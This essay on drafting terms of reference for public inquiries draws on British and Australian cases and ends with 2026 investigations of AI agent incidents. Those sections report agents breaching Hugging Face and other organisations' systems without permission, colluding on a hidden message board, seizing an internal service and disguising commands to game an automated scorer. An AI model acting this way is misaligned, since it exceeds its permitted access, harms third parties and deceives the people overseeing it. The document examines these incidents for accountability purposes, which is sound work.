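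Days after Hutton reported in January 2004, the government set up a review of the intelligence under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service. His committee examined why the intelligence had been so wrong and how the government had used it. Its report that July criticised the dossier for including the 45-minute claim without stating what sort of weapon it was thought to refer to, a point very close to the distinction Hutton had ruled out. The decision to go to war was left to the Iraq Inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, which began in 2009, covered the years from 2001, and reported in 2016, thirteen years after Kelly's death. Baroness Prashar, one of its members, told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that the inquiry's terms were very wide because the prime minister did not want to seem to be covering anything up.

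### What the Grenfell terms left out

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of mainly social housing in west London, killed 72 people in June 2017. Sir Martin Moore-Bick, a retired judge, consulted the public before recommending terms of reference to the prime minister, Theresa May. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2017) received 554 written responses. Most favoured the broadest possible remit, and about 18% specifically asked for it to include housing policy.

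The inquiry's terms extended well beyond the immediate cause of the fire to the tower's refurbishment, the adequacy of building regulations and industry practice, and how the authorities had responded to residents' warnings. But Moore-Bick advised against covering social housing policy, or every aspect of the relationship between the estate's residents and their landlord. He gave two reasons in his letter, which Inside Housing's *Grenfell inquiry* reproduces. The inquiry had to identify dangerous defects quickly because other towers might have them. He also considered the wider questions social, economic and political, and so unsuitable for a judge-led inquiry.

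May accepted the terms without amendment. An exclusion that the commissioner announces with reasons at the start is much better than one that participants discover halfway through. The weakness here was the plan for the excluded subject. Moore-Bick had suggested that a separate body, whose members knew about social housing and local government finance, examine it in parallel. Instead, the housing minister would meet tenants and the government would consider what to do next. May promised in the UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry terms of reference published* that the questions would not go unanswered. Olesea Matcovschi, who chaired a residents' association, replied that the questions needed "independent scrutiny" and could not be left to politicians, according to HuffPost's *Grenfell Fire Probe Condemned For Ignoring Social Housing*.

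The exclusion probably did less harm than the residents feared. The terms covered their fire warnings, so the inquiry could still examine how the landlord had treated them, and its final report in 2024 described a relationship full of distrust. Parliament also tightened the regulation of social landlords in 2023. But no independent body with an inquiry's powers examined whether national housing policy had helped produce that relationship.

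An exclusion is causing trouble if counsel repeatedly has to stop a line of questioning just as it reaches a reason, or if the body meant to take over the subject still doesn't exist months later. Moore-Bick excluded a subject several causal steps from the fire. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, which were only one step from the breach. For each exclusion, the drafter should write down the reason, who will examine the subject instead, and by when. If nobody will examine it, the commissioner should at least say so.

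### Systems and the Robodebt questions

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, is the closest of these cases to an AI incident. An automated system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging would give her an income of A$500 every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits. Unless she could show otherwise, the department would demand money back. The government eventually cancelled or repaid more than 400,000 debts.

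The government set up a royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, in August 2022. The terms in the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Letters Patent* begin by defining the system. The department had changed the scheme several times, renaming it each time, so they list the early pilots, a manual program and three later versions. If they had named only the Online Compliance Intervention, the version that caused the public outcry, the scope would have ended in February 2017, although the averaging went on until November 2019.

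AI systems are even harder to identify by name. Developers update models every few months, sell the same model in several products, and use other models to monitor it. A mandate is safer if it defines the system by what it did, and then adds its earlier and later versions and anything that controlled or checked it. If the definition is too narrow, witnesses will say that a document concerns "a different system", or the logs will show a component that the mandate does not mention.

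The rest of the terms were mostly about decisions. Holmes had to inquire into who was responsible for the scheme's design, what advice informed it, and "any concerns raised regarding the legality or fairness" of the scheme. She also had to establish how the government responded to complaints and legal challenges, roughly when it knew or should have known that the debts might be invalid, and whether it tried to discourage scrutiny. A further direction required her to concentrate on senior people.

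The question about the scheme's design had no start date, so the commission could go back to 2014, before the scheme existed. In *Justice for Robodebt*, Greggery (2023), one of the barristers assisting Holmes, describes what the commission found. In 2014, government lawyers advised that the law required officials to use a person's actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, a brief for the minister still made clear that the scheme would need new legislation. Within three days of getting the signed brief back, the department that ran welfare payments had drafted a Cabinet proposal stating that no new legislation was needed. The scheme's description had changed but its substance had not, and no official could clearly explain the reversal. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal in March.

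If the drafters had asked Holmes only whether the system worked properly, she could have reported that it did more or less what its designers intended, and the natural recommendation would have been a better formula. Because they asked about legal concerns, she was able to find that officials had known of the problem before the first debt notice went out. They also asked how the government handled later complaints, which led her to the people who might have stopped the scheme. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* summarises the parts of the report on government lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner.

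Despite this inquiry's wide terms, Holmes reported in under eleven months, though she needed extensions. In that time her staff obtained more than 900,000 documents and called more than 100 witnesses. It probably helped that the terms did not require her to pursue any matter that another inquiry or court case was dealing with adequately.

### Did the narrow terms cause the gaps?

A later inquiry that finds more than an earlier one has usually also had more time, better access and a different government, so the earlier inquiry's terms of reference may not fully explain the difference.

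Robodebt shows the danger of this inference. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the Australian government, investigated the scheme in early 2017 on his office's own initiative, so no minister had narrowed the scope. His report in April found the scheme was operating consistently with the law. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the royal commission criticised the office for not getting or recommending outside legal advice, and found its report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy".

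A senior official had also intentionally misled the Ombudsman's staff, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found to be corrupt conduct. Holmes had already found that the official did not mention the 2014 legal advice at a meeting in January 2017. When the Ombudsman did receive the advice, it came with a false explanation that the scheme had since changed. The Ombudsman needed honest answers and an independent lawyer, which wider terms would not have provided. Holmes could compel evidence, and by the time she started work, a court had declared one of the debts invalid and a new government had taken office.

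At Mid Staffordshire the case against the terms is stronger, because Francis wrote at the time that they prevented him from investigating the regulators. The change of government in May 2010 may also help explain the second inquiry. The new health secretary, Andrew Lansley, announced it a month later and, in Hansard's *Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2010), called it "what should have been announced" in March 2009. But the election can't be the whole explanation. The Health Foundation's *'The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry' final report* records that Burnham had already accepted the recommendation for a wider inquiry.

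The two inquiries also differed in their access to evidence. Francis could compel evidence only in the later one. He told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that he had used the power just once, but was not sure how much cooperation he would have had without it. He also said that people told him things in the earlier inquiry, which sat in private, that they would not have told him in public. The later inquiry could build on everything he had already collected, so some of the apparent benefit of its wider terms came from that earlier work.

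Hutton also stated on record that he left a question out because of his terms of reference. That explains the omission, but it doesn't show that he would have answered the question well with wider terms. Butler had four colleagues, including a former head of the armed forces, and access to highly classified papers. By then, coalition forces had also searched for several more months without finding the weapons.

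There is good evidence that narrow terms leave questions unasked, but much less that the same investigators would have found the right answers under wider terms. To judge a particular case, it helps to check whether anyone raised the missing question at the time, whether the investigators turned it down because of their terms, and whether they had the powers and expertise to answer it. If they never turned it down, as with the Ombudsman, the commissioner should look at access before rewriting the scope.

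### The case for a narrow first inquiry

A commissioner may have good reason to keep the first inquiry narrow. In July 2020, between the first and second waves of Covid-19, Emma Norris of the Institute for Government wanted a rapid review of the British government's response to be done that year, followed by a full statutory inquiry. She told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that even an interim report from a full inquiry would come too late. The barrister Jason Beer said public inquiries took three years on average, and he did not think that one inquiry into the pandemic could be both quick and comprehensive.

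The British cases support them on speed. Butler reported in about five months and Hutton in a little over six. Francis took under seven months to report on the hospital, but about 32 to report on the bodies that supervised it. If he had tried to do both at once, the trust's new managers would have waited years for his findings on patient care.

Speed may matter even more with AI. When an agent escapes from a test environment, other companies are probably running similar agents in similar environments. A report within six weeks on how the agent got out would help their engineers more than a complete history three years later, when nobody would still be using the model.

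After a narrow report, the commissioner may decide that no further inquiry is needed. When Burnham set up the first Francis inquiry, he said that a full public inquiry was unnecessary because of "the thoroughness of the reports already produced". None of those reports had explained why the regulators missed the problem. Each extra inquiry also makes witnesses describe painful events again, and records go missing in between. Alastair Stark, the inquiry scholar, warned the same committee that a report rushed out in three months loses legitimacy if it turns out to be wrong.

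A commissioner who wants a fast first inquiry should therefore commit to the next step in that inquiry's terms of reference. The terms can describe the work as a first stage, require the investigators to list the questions they could not pursue, and set a date for deciding who will pursue them. They should also require the company to preserve evidence on those questions, including the model itself, even though the first team will not examine it. Alternatively, the commissioner can widen the terms of the first inquiry while it is under way, as NASA did for the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and British ministers did for the Post Office Horizon inquiry.

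### Checking the terms against the chain of causes

A drafter can test for most of these faults in an afternoon. The drafter writes down the immediate failure in one sentence, asks why it happened, and then asks why about each answer, moving from the model to its training, its deployment, the managers who approved it and the regulator. At each step, the drafter checks whether the draft terms would let investigators pursue and report on that answer.

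Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI agent to sort emergency calls. On 3 March the agent classifies a cardiac arrest as non-urgent, and the patient dies. The draft terms of reference for the investigation are "to examine the ambulance service's handling of the call on 3 March, and to make recommendations".

| Level | A possible answer to "why?" | Could investigators pursue it under the draft? |
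|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent often misunderstood callers with strong accents. | Only in part. They could study this call, but comparing it with others might be out of scope. |
| Training | The developer had few recordings of such callers and did not test for the problem. | No. The developer is not in scope, and it trained the model long before 3 March. |
| Deployment | In January the service stopped having a person check calls that the agent classed as non-urgent. | Doubtful. A lawyer could argue that this was not part of handling the call. |
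| Management | The service's board saw complaints from a pilot but went ahead to cut waiting times. | No. |
| Regulator | The regulator accepted the developer's test results without checking them. | No. |

The draft would limit the investigators to describing one phone call. A better wording would be "to examine why the agent misclassified the call on 3 March and any similar calls, including the development, testing, purchase, use and oversight of the agent and its earlier versions, by any organisation". This wording sets no start date because the relevant decisions could go back to the agent's first version.

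The answers in the table are guesses, and the real cause may be something else, but they still let the drafter check whether the terms leave room for an answer. One guess at each level is too few, though. For example, the agent might have understood callers well until an update in February, or the audio might have been poor. It helps to ask both an engineer who has built a similar system and someone who has dealt with one as a caller, since they will think of different things.

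The terms need only permit investigators to examine each level, without requiring a full examination of all of them. If the drafter makes every "why" a compulsory question, investigators must answer each one even after they have found the cause elsewhere. The later Mid Staffordshire terms left the precise scope to the chair, and Holmes could drop matters that others were dealing with.

The chain of causes also has to stop somewhere. Above the regulator are the legislature and the budget, and above those are questions like those Moore-Bick declined to take on. A sensible place to stop is where nobody who receives the report could act on the answer, or where another body is already looking into it. The terms of reference should exclude whatever lies just beyond that point, give the reason, and name who will examine it.

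The investigators should repeat the exercise a few weeks into the work, using the logs and first interviews in place of guesses. If an answer falls outside the terms, they can ask the commissioner to change them while the witnesses are still available.

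## Keeping the scope small enough to finish

Terms wide enough to reach root causes can give investigators more work than they can do. British statutory inquiries that reported in the five years before February 2025 took nearly five years on average, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025). *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025) puts the average cost at £8.2 million between 2005 and 2014 and £69.4 million over the next ten years. People often blame scope creep, meaning that the work grows beyond what the mandate intended or what time and money allow. They use the phrase for three problems that need different remedies.

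### Three problems called scope creep

In many cases the terms were too wide from the start, rather than expanding later. Usually within weeks, investigators list the witnesses and documents the terms require and find that they could not get through half the list by the reporting date. McKee and colleagues trace the problem to ministers who avoid hard conversations about scope and priorities, sometimes deliberately, and leave the inquiry to work them out. Only the commissioner can properly fix this, by cutting questions from the terms.

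In other cases the wording is reasonable but the chair reads it widely, which shows up as a work plan that grows although nobody has changed the terms. The Infected Blood Inquiry examined how thousands of British patients came to receive blood products contaminated with HIV or hepatitis. Its terms covered the "nature, adequacy and timeliness of the response of government". Sir Brian Langstaff, the chair, took this to include the government's response to his own recommendations, so he kept the inquiry open after publishing his final report in May 2024. It closed on 31 March 2026, having spent £2.5 million in its last year, according to the Infected Blood Inquiry (2026). That is cheap for a large inquiry, and Langstaff had good reason to doubt that ministers would act without someone watching. But a commissioner who wants to avoid such an extension should add an end date to any phrase like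 "the response of government".

The third problem is pressure to add subjects once the work is under way. People whom the terms leave out write to the chair, or new groups ask to take part. Ireton says the chair must resist such pressure, which she calls "mission creep". This is hard because each request tends to be small and sensible. Suppose investigators are two months into examining how one company's agent escaped from a test, and a second company reports a similar escape. Adding it would bring in another set of engineers, logs and lawyers, so a separate short investigation would be better unless the two escapes appear to share a cause. If a new subject does belong in the original investigation, the chair should ask the commissioner to widen the terms formally.

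### Four long inquiries

The Bloody Sunday Inquiry had some of the narrowest terms of any major British inquiry. They covered a single day, 30 January 1972, when soldiers shot dead thirteen people at a march in Londonderry, and any new information about that day's events. Tony Blair announced the inquiry in January 1998 and Lord Saville reported in June 2010, at a cost of nearly £200 million. Saville tried to account for each death individually, and more than 900 people gave oral evidence. Soldiers also went to court and won the right to anonymity, then the right to testify outside Londonderry. The drafters could hardly have chosen a shorter period. They might have specified how much detail the inquiry needed to go into, but the families had waited 26 years for that detail.

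The Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse, by contrast, had to consider how far state and non-state institutions in England and Wales had failed in their duty to protect children from sexual abuse. Its terms set no start date and potentially covered every school, church, council, hospital and police force. The inquiry lost its first two chairs within months of its launch in 2014, because survivors objected to their links with former politicians. The government then restarted it with statutory powers under Dame Lowell Goddard, a New Zealand judge, who resigned in 2016 and told MPs that the inquiry had become too large to manage on its budget. It reported in October 2022 under its fourth chair, Alexis Jay, after more than seven years and at a cost of more than £180 million.

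The Undercover Policing Inquiry followed revelations that police officers had spied on political campaigners and deceived women into relationships. Its terms, published in July 2015, cover undercover operations by English and Welsh forces since 1968. The remit is wide, but McKee and colleagues attribute much of the delay before the first public hearing, in November 2020, to disputes with the Metropolitan Police over what information to disclose and how to hear oral evidence. The inquiry was still running in December 2025.

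The UK Covid-19 Inquiry aims to produce a factual account of the pandemic response in all four UK nations and to identify lessons for the next pandemic. The first aim alone has three topics with 37 sub-clauses between them. Boris Johnson announced the inquiry in May 2021, and it formally began in June 2022. Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, has divided it into ten modules. The sixth report, *Care Sector (Module 6) Report*, came out on 20 October 2026, and the last is not expected before 2027.

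The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Financial Report to 31 December 2025* (2026) puts spending at £204.0 million by that date. About £117 million of this went on lawyers, including £53 million for those representing participants. Government departments had spent another £111 million responding to the inquiry by September 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026). That is roughly £1 for every £2 the inquiry spends, so a commissioner who budgets only for the inquiry will underestimate the cost of broad terms of reference.

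Other countries investigated the same pandemic with far fewer public hearings. The British inquiry had held more than 200 days of them by late 2025, while New Zealand's royal commission held five days and the Dutch Safety Board held none. The Board's legal purpose is limited to preventing future harm or reducing its consequences. Neither body tried to give bereaved families the public reckoning that many British families wanted.

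Wide terms of reference explain much of the delay in the Covid and child abuse inquiries, but only part of it in the undercover policing inquiry and very little of it in the Bloody Sunday inquiry.

### Public consultation on the Covid terms

Johnson published draft terms for the Covid inquiry in March 2022, and Hallett consulted the public on them for about four weeks. She received more than 20,000 responses and met bereaved families around the country. The draft included very little about children beyond school closures. Hallett recommended adding the effects on children, young people and the population's mental health, and making unequal effects a theme of the whole inquiry. The government adopted these changes in the final terms that June.

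The draft was already very broad before the consultation, but almost every substantial change after it added work, and children later got a module of their own. Asking the public what a draft has missed is likely to expand it. A parent who wants school closures included doesn't have to do the extra work, and hardly anyone asks the chair to drop a subject that matters to somebody else.

The consultation's effect on trust is harder to judge, because nobody knows how far the public would have trusted the inquiry without it. An inquiry that ignored children after more than a year of disrupted schooling would have looked badly out of touch, and it would probably have faced demands to add them later, when doing so would have been harder. People who find their own concern in the terms of reference also have less reason to suspect a cover-up. An article in The Political Quarterly concludes that consulting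 on terms may help but is unlikely to satisfy everybody.

A chair can also consult widely but refuse a popular addition, as Moore-Bick did with social housing policy after the Grenfell fire. A better consultation would publish the reporting date and budget with the draft, and ask people to rank the questions. Anyone who proposed adding a question would have to say which existing one to drop. For an AI incident, a week might be enough to consult the people harmed, other developers and a few independent engineers.

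### The Lords report of 2024 and what followed

The House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee reported in September 2024 that terms of reference were often too wide and that inquiries should collect sufficient evidence "rather than exhaustive quantities", according to New Law Journal's *Lords slam lengthy inquiries*. It wanted ministers to consider putting an indicative deadline in the terms, which a chair could exceed only with the minister's permission, for instance if new evidence opened up a new line of inquiry. For long inquiries, ministers could also require interim reports and regular public updates. The committee repeated a 2014 recommendation that staff planning an inquiry first carry out a scoping exercise covering time and cost.

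The government accepted all of these in February 2025, but softened them somewhat. It agreed that a deadline "may be appropriate" in some circumstances, but warned that nobody can accurately predict an inquiry's length before knowing how much evidence and how many witnesses there will be. The Cabinet Office response did not address whether a chair should need permission to run late. The government promised to cover deadlines, interim reports and scoping exercises in published guidance, which is weaker than changing the law.

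The government rejected a proposal that ministers announce only draft terms at first and publish final ones after agreeing them with the chair, saying that two formal sets of terms would risk confusion. But Johnson's government had published draft terms for the Covid inquiry three years earlier, and there is little sign that anyone confused them with the final version.

In an April 2025 debate, the committee's chair, Lord Norton, said that the government had accepted 19 of the 33 recommendations a similar committee made in 2014 but, as far as he could tell, had implemented none of them (Parallel Parliament, *Public Inquiries*, 2025). Ministers must now consult the Cabinet Office when they are considering an inquiry, which the Home Office had not done before announcing one on grooming gangs. But in *Public inquiries*, a July 2026 review for the Nuffield Foundation, Williams found that none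 of the many reports on inquiries had led the government to coordinate its reform efforts, and called this "a significant political failure".

### Tools for limiting the work, and how they fail

A commissioner can rank the questions in the terms, so that investigators must answer the first two or three and take up the rest only if time allows. This works best when the ranking follows the inquiry's purpose. If the aim is to prevent a recurrence, the question of how an agent got past its controls should come before the question of how the company handled the press. The ranking fails if the top question can't be answered and uses up all the time, so the terms should let investigators report what they have found and move on. Ranking can also fail politically, because a family whose question is fifth on the list will reasonably conclude that it may never get an answer.

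Investigators can then draw up a list of issues, the detailed questions through which they interpret their terms of reference. A good list helps witnesses prepare and lets the chair justify refusing irrelevant material. But every party's lawyers will suggest additions, and if the chair accepts most of them, the list will in effect widen the terms of reference without the commissioner's approval. One safeguard is to note beside each issue the clause it comes from and the finding or recommendation that could depend on the answer. Investigators can usually drop an issue if no finding or recommendation could depend on it.

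Modules split a large inquiry into parts, each with its own hearings and often its own report. Hallett's modules have let the Covid inquiry publish six reports before finishing. But dividing the work doesn't reduce it, and some witnesses have to come back several times. A cause that runs through several modules may also get proper attention in none of them. The order matters a great deal too, because people waiting for the last module have to wait until all the others are done.

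Two or three phases are easier to control than ten modules. Canada's inquiry into the 2000 E. coli outbreak in the water supply of Walkerton, Ontario, first examined what had happened in the town and then how to protect drinking water across the province. The inquiry into the murder of three girls at a dance class in Southport in 2024 also works in phases. It held all its first-phase hearings in the financial year to March 2026, spent £6.2 million that year, and published its first-phase report on 13 April (Southport Inquiry, 2026). An AI investigation could deal with one incident first and leave industry-wide rules to a second phase.

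Investigators can also examine a sample of cases. The child abuse inquiry could not investigate every institution, so it ran fifteen investigations and used case studies within them, such as the Diocese of Chichester for the Church of England. Notorious cases can show how a failure happened, but investigators need a random sample to estimate how common it was, and AI logs make it easy to draw one. If 300 randomly chosen transcripts contain no example of an agent tampering with its logs, the true rate is probably below 1%, with about 95% confidence. But a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 1,000 cases in 100,000 transcripts, and one of those might be the disaster. It is safer to combine a random sample with a targeted search for the worst cases, and to preserve everything that neither covers.

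A deadline makes the chair drop minor questions. If the chair needs approval to extend it, someone has to explain the delay in public. But a minister may grant every request automatically, which would make the deadline meaningless, or refuse one because the inquiry has found something embarrassing. A party that wants to hide evidence can also delay handing it over until the deadline passes. The terms should therefore require the minister to publish reasons for any refusal, and should not allow a refusal when the minister's own department caused the delay.

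Interim reports get urgent findings out early, but they take staff away from the main work and can commit a chair to a conclusion that later evidence undermines. They also achieve little if nobody acts on them. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the Post Office Horizon inquiry, published an interim report on compensation in 2023. In the April 2025 debate, Baroness Ludford complained that the Post Office and the government had still not delivered fair compensation.

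### Sizing the work

The scoping exercise that the Lords wanted can begin with an estimate of how long the document review will take. The drafter multiplies the number of organisations by the number of years in scope and by the number of documents each organisation is likely to produce per year. Dividing that total by the number of documents a reviewer can read in an hour gives the hours of review, and dividing those hours by the hours the team can work in a year gives the number of years needed.

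Suppose a government wants to investigate an AI agent that wrongly stopped people's disability benefits. The draft terms cover twelve organisations over six years: the developer, the benefits department, a regulator and nine other public bodies that used the same agent. Assume each organisation holds 40,000 potentially relevant documents for each year, a reviewer reads 40 an hour, and the inquiry has 20 reviewers who each spend 1,500 hours a year reading.

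| | Organisations and years | Documents | Reviewer hours | Time for 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide terms | 12 organisations for 6 years | 2,880,000 | 72,000 | 2.4 years |
| Narrowed evenly | 4 organisations for 2 years | 320,000 | 8,000 | about 3 months |
| Narrowed selectively | 2 organisations for 6 years, 4 others for 1 year | 640,000 | 16,000 | about 6 months |

Cutting both the number of organisations and the number of years to a third cuts the reading to a ninth. But a two-year period could easily miss the decisions that led to the failure, as the start date did at Mid Staffordshire. The selective version covers all six years for the developer and the benefits department, where the root causes are most likely to be, and only the year of the failure for four other bodies. The reading takes twice as long as under the evenly narrowed version, but less than a quarter of the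 time that the wide terms need.

The number of documents is the weakest assumption. It could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three, so the drafter should ask each organisation for an estimate before settling the terms. For comparison, the Robodebt royal commission obtained more than 900,000 documents. The calculation also leaves out interviews, hearings, drafting and the warning letters that a British inquiry must send to people it intends to criticise. This work could take longer than reading the documents.

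If a language model could safely set aside 80% of the documents, the wide terms would need about six months of human reading instead of 2.4 years. McKee and colleagues reported in December 2025 that inquiries had not yet adopted AI for going through disclosed evidence, although others were testing it. Investigators would have to check a random sample of what the model discarded, and they shouldn't rely on a model made by the company under investigation. Faster reading also wouldn't speed up the questioning of witnesses, so it isn't a good reason to leave the terms wide.

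### Delay that no wording cures

The calculation assumes that the documents arrive on time. In many inquiries they don't, and critics of wide terms may be blaming the drafter for delay that the investigated bodies caused. The Undercover Policing Inquiry's slow start is good evidence for this view. McKee and colleagues also argue that unprepared and defensive public bodies raise both their own costs and the inquiry's. McKee and colleagues expect the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, to speed up disclosure. The bill, which was still before Parliament in December 2025, would require public officials to be candid and to assist inquiries, with possible criminal penalties for those who intentionally withhold information.

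In the benefits example, a six-month delay in disclosure would add about a fifth to the reading time under the wide terms but nearly double it under the selective ones. Narrowing the terms therefore helps much less when the other side is obstructive. It still helps a little, because a request for one agent's test results from one year is harder to evade than a request for everything about the agent, and investigators are more likely to notice if a company leaves something out.

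A fixed deadline can make obstruction worse by giving organisations that hold evidence an incentive to withhold it until time runs out. A mandate could instead start the time limit only once every organisation has certified that its disclosure is complete, and require each certification date to be published. An organisation could still certify late or falsely, but the public would at least see who had delayed the report.

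## What three AI incident mandates of 2026 asked and left out

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the Australian government each agreed or issued a mandate to examine actions AI agents had taken without permission. All three investigations were small enough to finish in weeks or months, so delay was not the main risk, but their terms may not have covered the causes of the incidents.

### METR's list of questions

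Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, METR had published its view of what questions such an investigation should answer. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

According to The Decoder's summary, one part of the list covers the misbehaviour: which models took part and in what conditions, which safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The other part covers root causes, where investigators would try to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably deal with the causes.

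METR also wrote that outside investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, they would also remove parts of the training data to see how that changed the model. METR acknowledged that this work could take weeks or months, and thought a narrower first investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner.

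The list is a good standard for judging the technical questions. It covers the model and its training thoroughly but has much less on the managers who approved a test or the staff who were supposed to monitor it.

### The three mandates side by side

OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood concerns the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's agreement covers four incidents in which Claude models, also taking cybersecurity tests, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Australia's review followed the discovery that OpenAI's models had accessed government websites without authorisation in June. OpenAI apologised for this in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

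| Clause | OpenAI with METR and Redwood | Anthropic with METR | Australian government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 July 2026 | September 2026 | 24 September 2026 |
| Investigators | Two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist | METR | The prime minister's department, with four other public bodies |
| Subject | Seven questions about the agents and their test | The four incidents, with no list of questions in Anthropic's outline | Whether laws, governance and information-sharing suit AI-driven cyber incidents |
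| Period | 26 June to 13 July | Includes transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents | None stated |
| Exclusions | Training origins, wider pattern, potential for worse behaviour, safeguards, extent of the compromise, OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes | None in the outline | None stated, though the terms never mention training or OpenAI's safeguards |
| Evidence | Data that OpenAI supplied, and conversations with its researchers | Wide access to transcripts and to staff, who may share confidential information | No stated power to obtain anything from OpenAI |
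| Time | Two days on site at first, six in the end | Eight weeks, longer if both sides agree | "Rapid", with no date |
| Publication | The investigators publish, but OpenAI may redact non-public information | Not in the outline | Not mentioned |

### The seven questions about OpenAI's agents

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their terms in useful detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. Their agreement with OpenAI contained seven questions, which amount to these:

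1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use, only under test, or never meant for release?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What key actions did they take, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate agents collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the misbehaviour?

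The first six questions closely resemble ones on METR's list, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. All seven concern the agents or their test, and none concerns a decision by a person at OpenAI.

OpenAI's addition was informative. The people who built the test estimate that agents cannot complete roughly 30 to 40% of its tasks in the intended way. Many agents therefore had an impossible task, and these were usually the ones that looked for ways to cheat. But the terms let the investigators ask what the test had contributed to the misbehaviour and barred them from asking the same about the training, so any explanation they gave was bound to lean towards the test.

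The exclusions removed nearly all of the root-cause half of METR's list. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how to correct it, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have been willing to do more serious harm. The two sides also excluded the safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

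Wijk and colleagues record one possible cause that they did not investigate because it was out of scope. The agents readily took on assignments from one another on their message board. A researcher pointed out that they had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain this behaviour. If that is right, the same training could produce the same behaviour in the next model.

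OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. Even within the chosen period, almost all the data the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later.

### Six days on site

The investigation was originally planned for two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice to look at more data, and they substantially revised the report each time. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way can show how agents behaved during the attack, but not reliably how many agents saw the message board and stayed out of it. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search for contact with the board and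 supplied 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set.

To check whether this evidence was complete, the investigators also picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have published on much weaker evidence. Nothing in their account suggests that the agreement entitled them to the other four days.

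The longer stay let them establish that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined in because they thought it would help the group. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had successfully disguised. These were all in small tests, and the agents' reasoning was always about fooling the automated scorer, not people.

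The three investigators could not run the main model, an unreleased research prototype, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. So even if the terms had let them ask whether the agents would have done something worse, they could not have tested this directly. They also had far more material than they could read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free credit for this, and METR took no payment for the work. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

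### What OpenAI's own report adds

OpenAI wrote a separate technical report on the breach, for which it could draw on internal records that the outside investigators never saw. The report covers events from early May, seven weeks before the start of the period the outside investigators examined.

The report describes several earlier chances to notice the problem. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down and made repairs, then resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not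 yet understand that agents had been communicating with one another, or why it mattered. On 19 July, six days after the main compromise ended, OpenAI detected the activity that led it to the Hugging Face attack.

Two of these decisions, on 27 June and in early July, fall within the period under investigation. METR and Redwood did not examine them because the mandate's questions were all about agents and it excluded OpenAI's own handling of the incident. A drafter who checked only the period would have missed this gap.

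OpenAI also reports that the agents that set up the July message board ran on a model trained during the weeks when an earlier board and unintended internet access were available. The model may have learned during that training that both were worth looking for. Testing this would require the access to training data that METR had called for.

The two reports also describe the agents' aims differently. OpenAI's introduction presents the attack as a by-product of models trying to solve their test, although a later section discusses "reward hacking", in which a model games its score instead of doing the task. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents were already sure their task was impossible, and that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Findings like this are a good reason to have outsiders read the transcripts.

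OpenAI's report is weakest on OpenAI's own judgement. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It leaves the company's procedures for such incidents in training and evaluation to a separate internal review. OpenAI itself engaged CrowdStrike, the security company that helped validate key findings. METR and Redwood did not see the report before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims. Readers have little besides OpenAI's account to explain why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

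### An excellent precedent or a partial one

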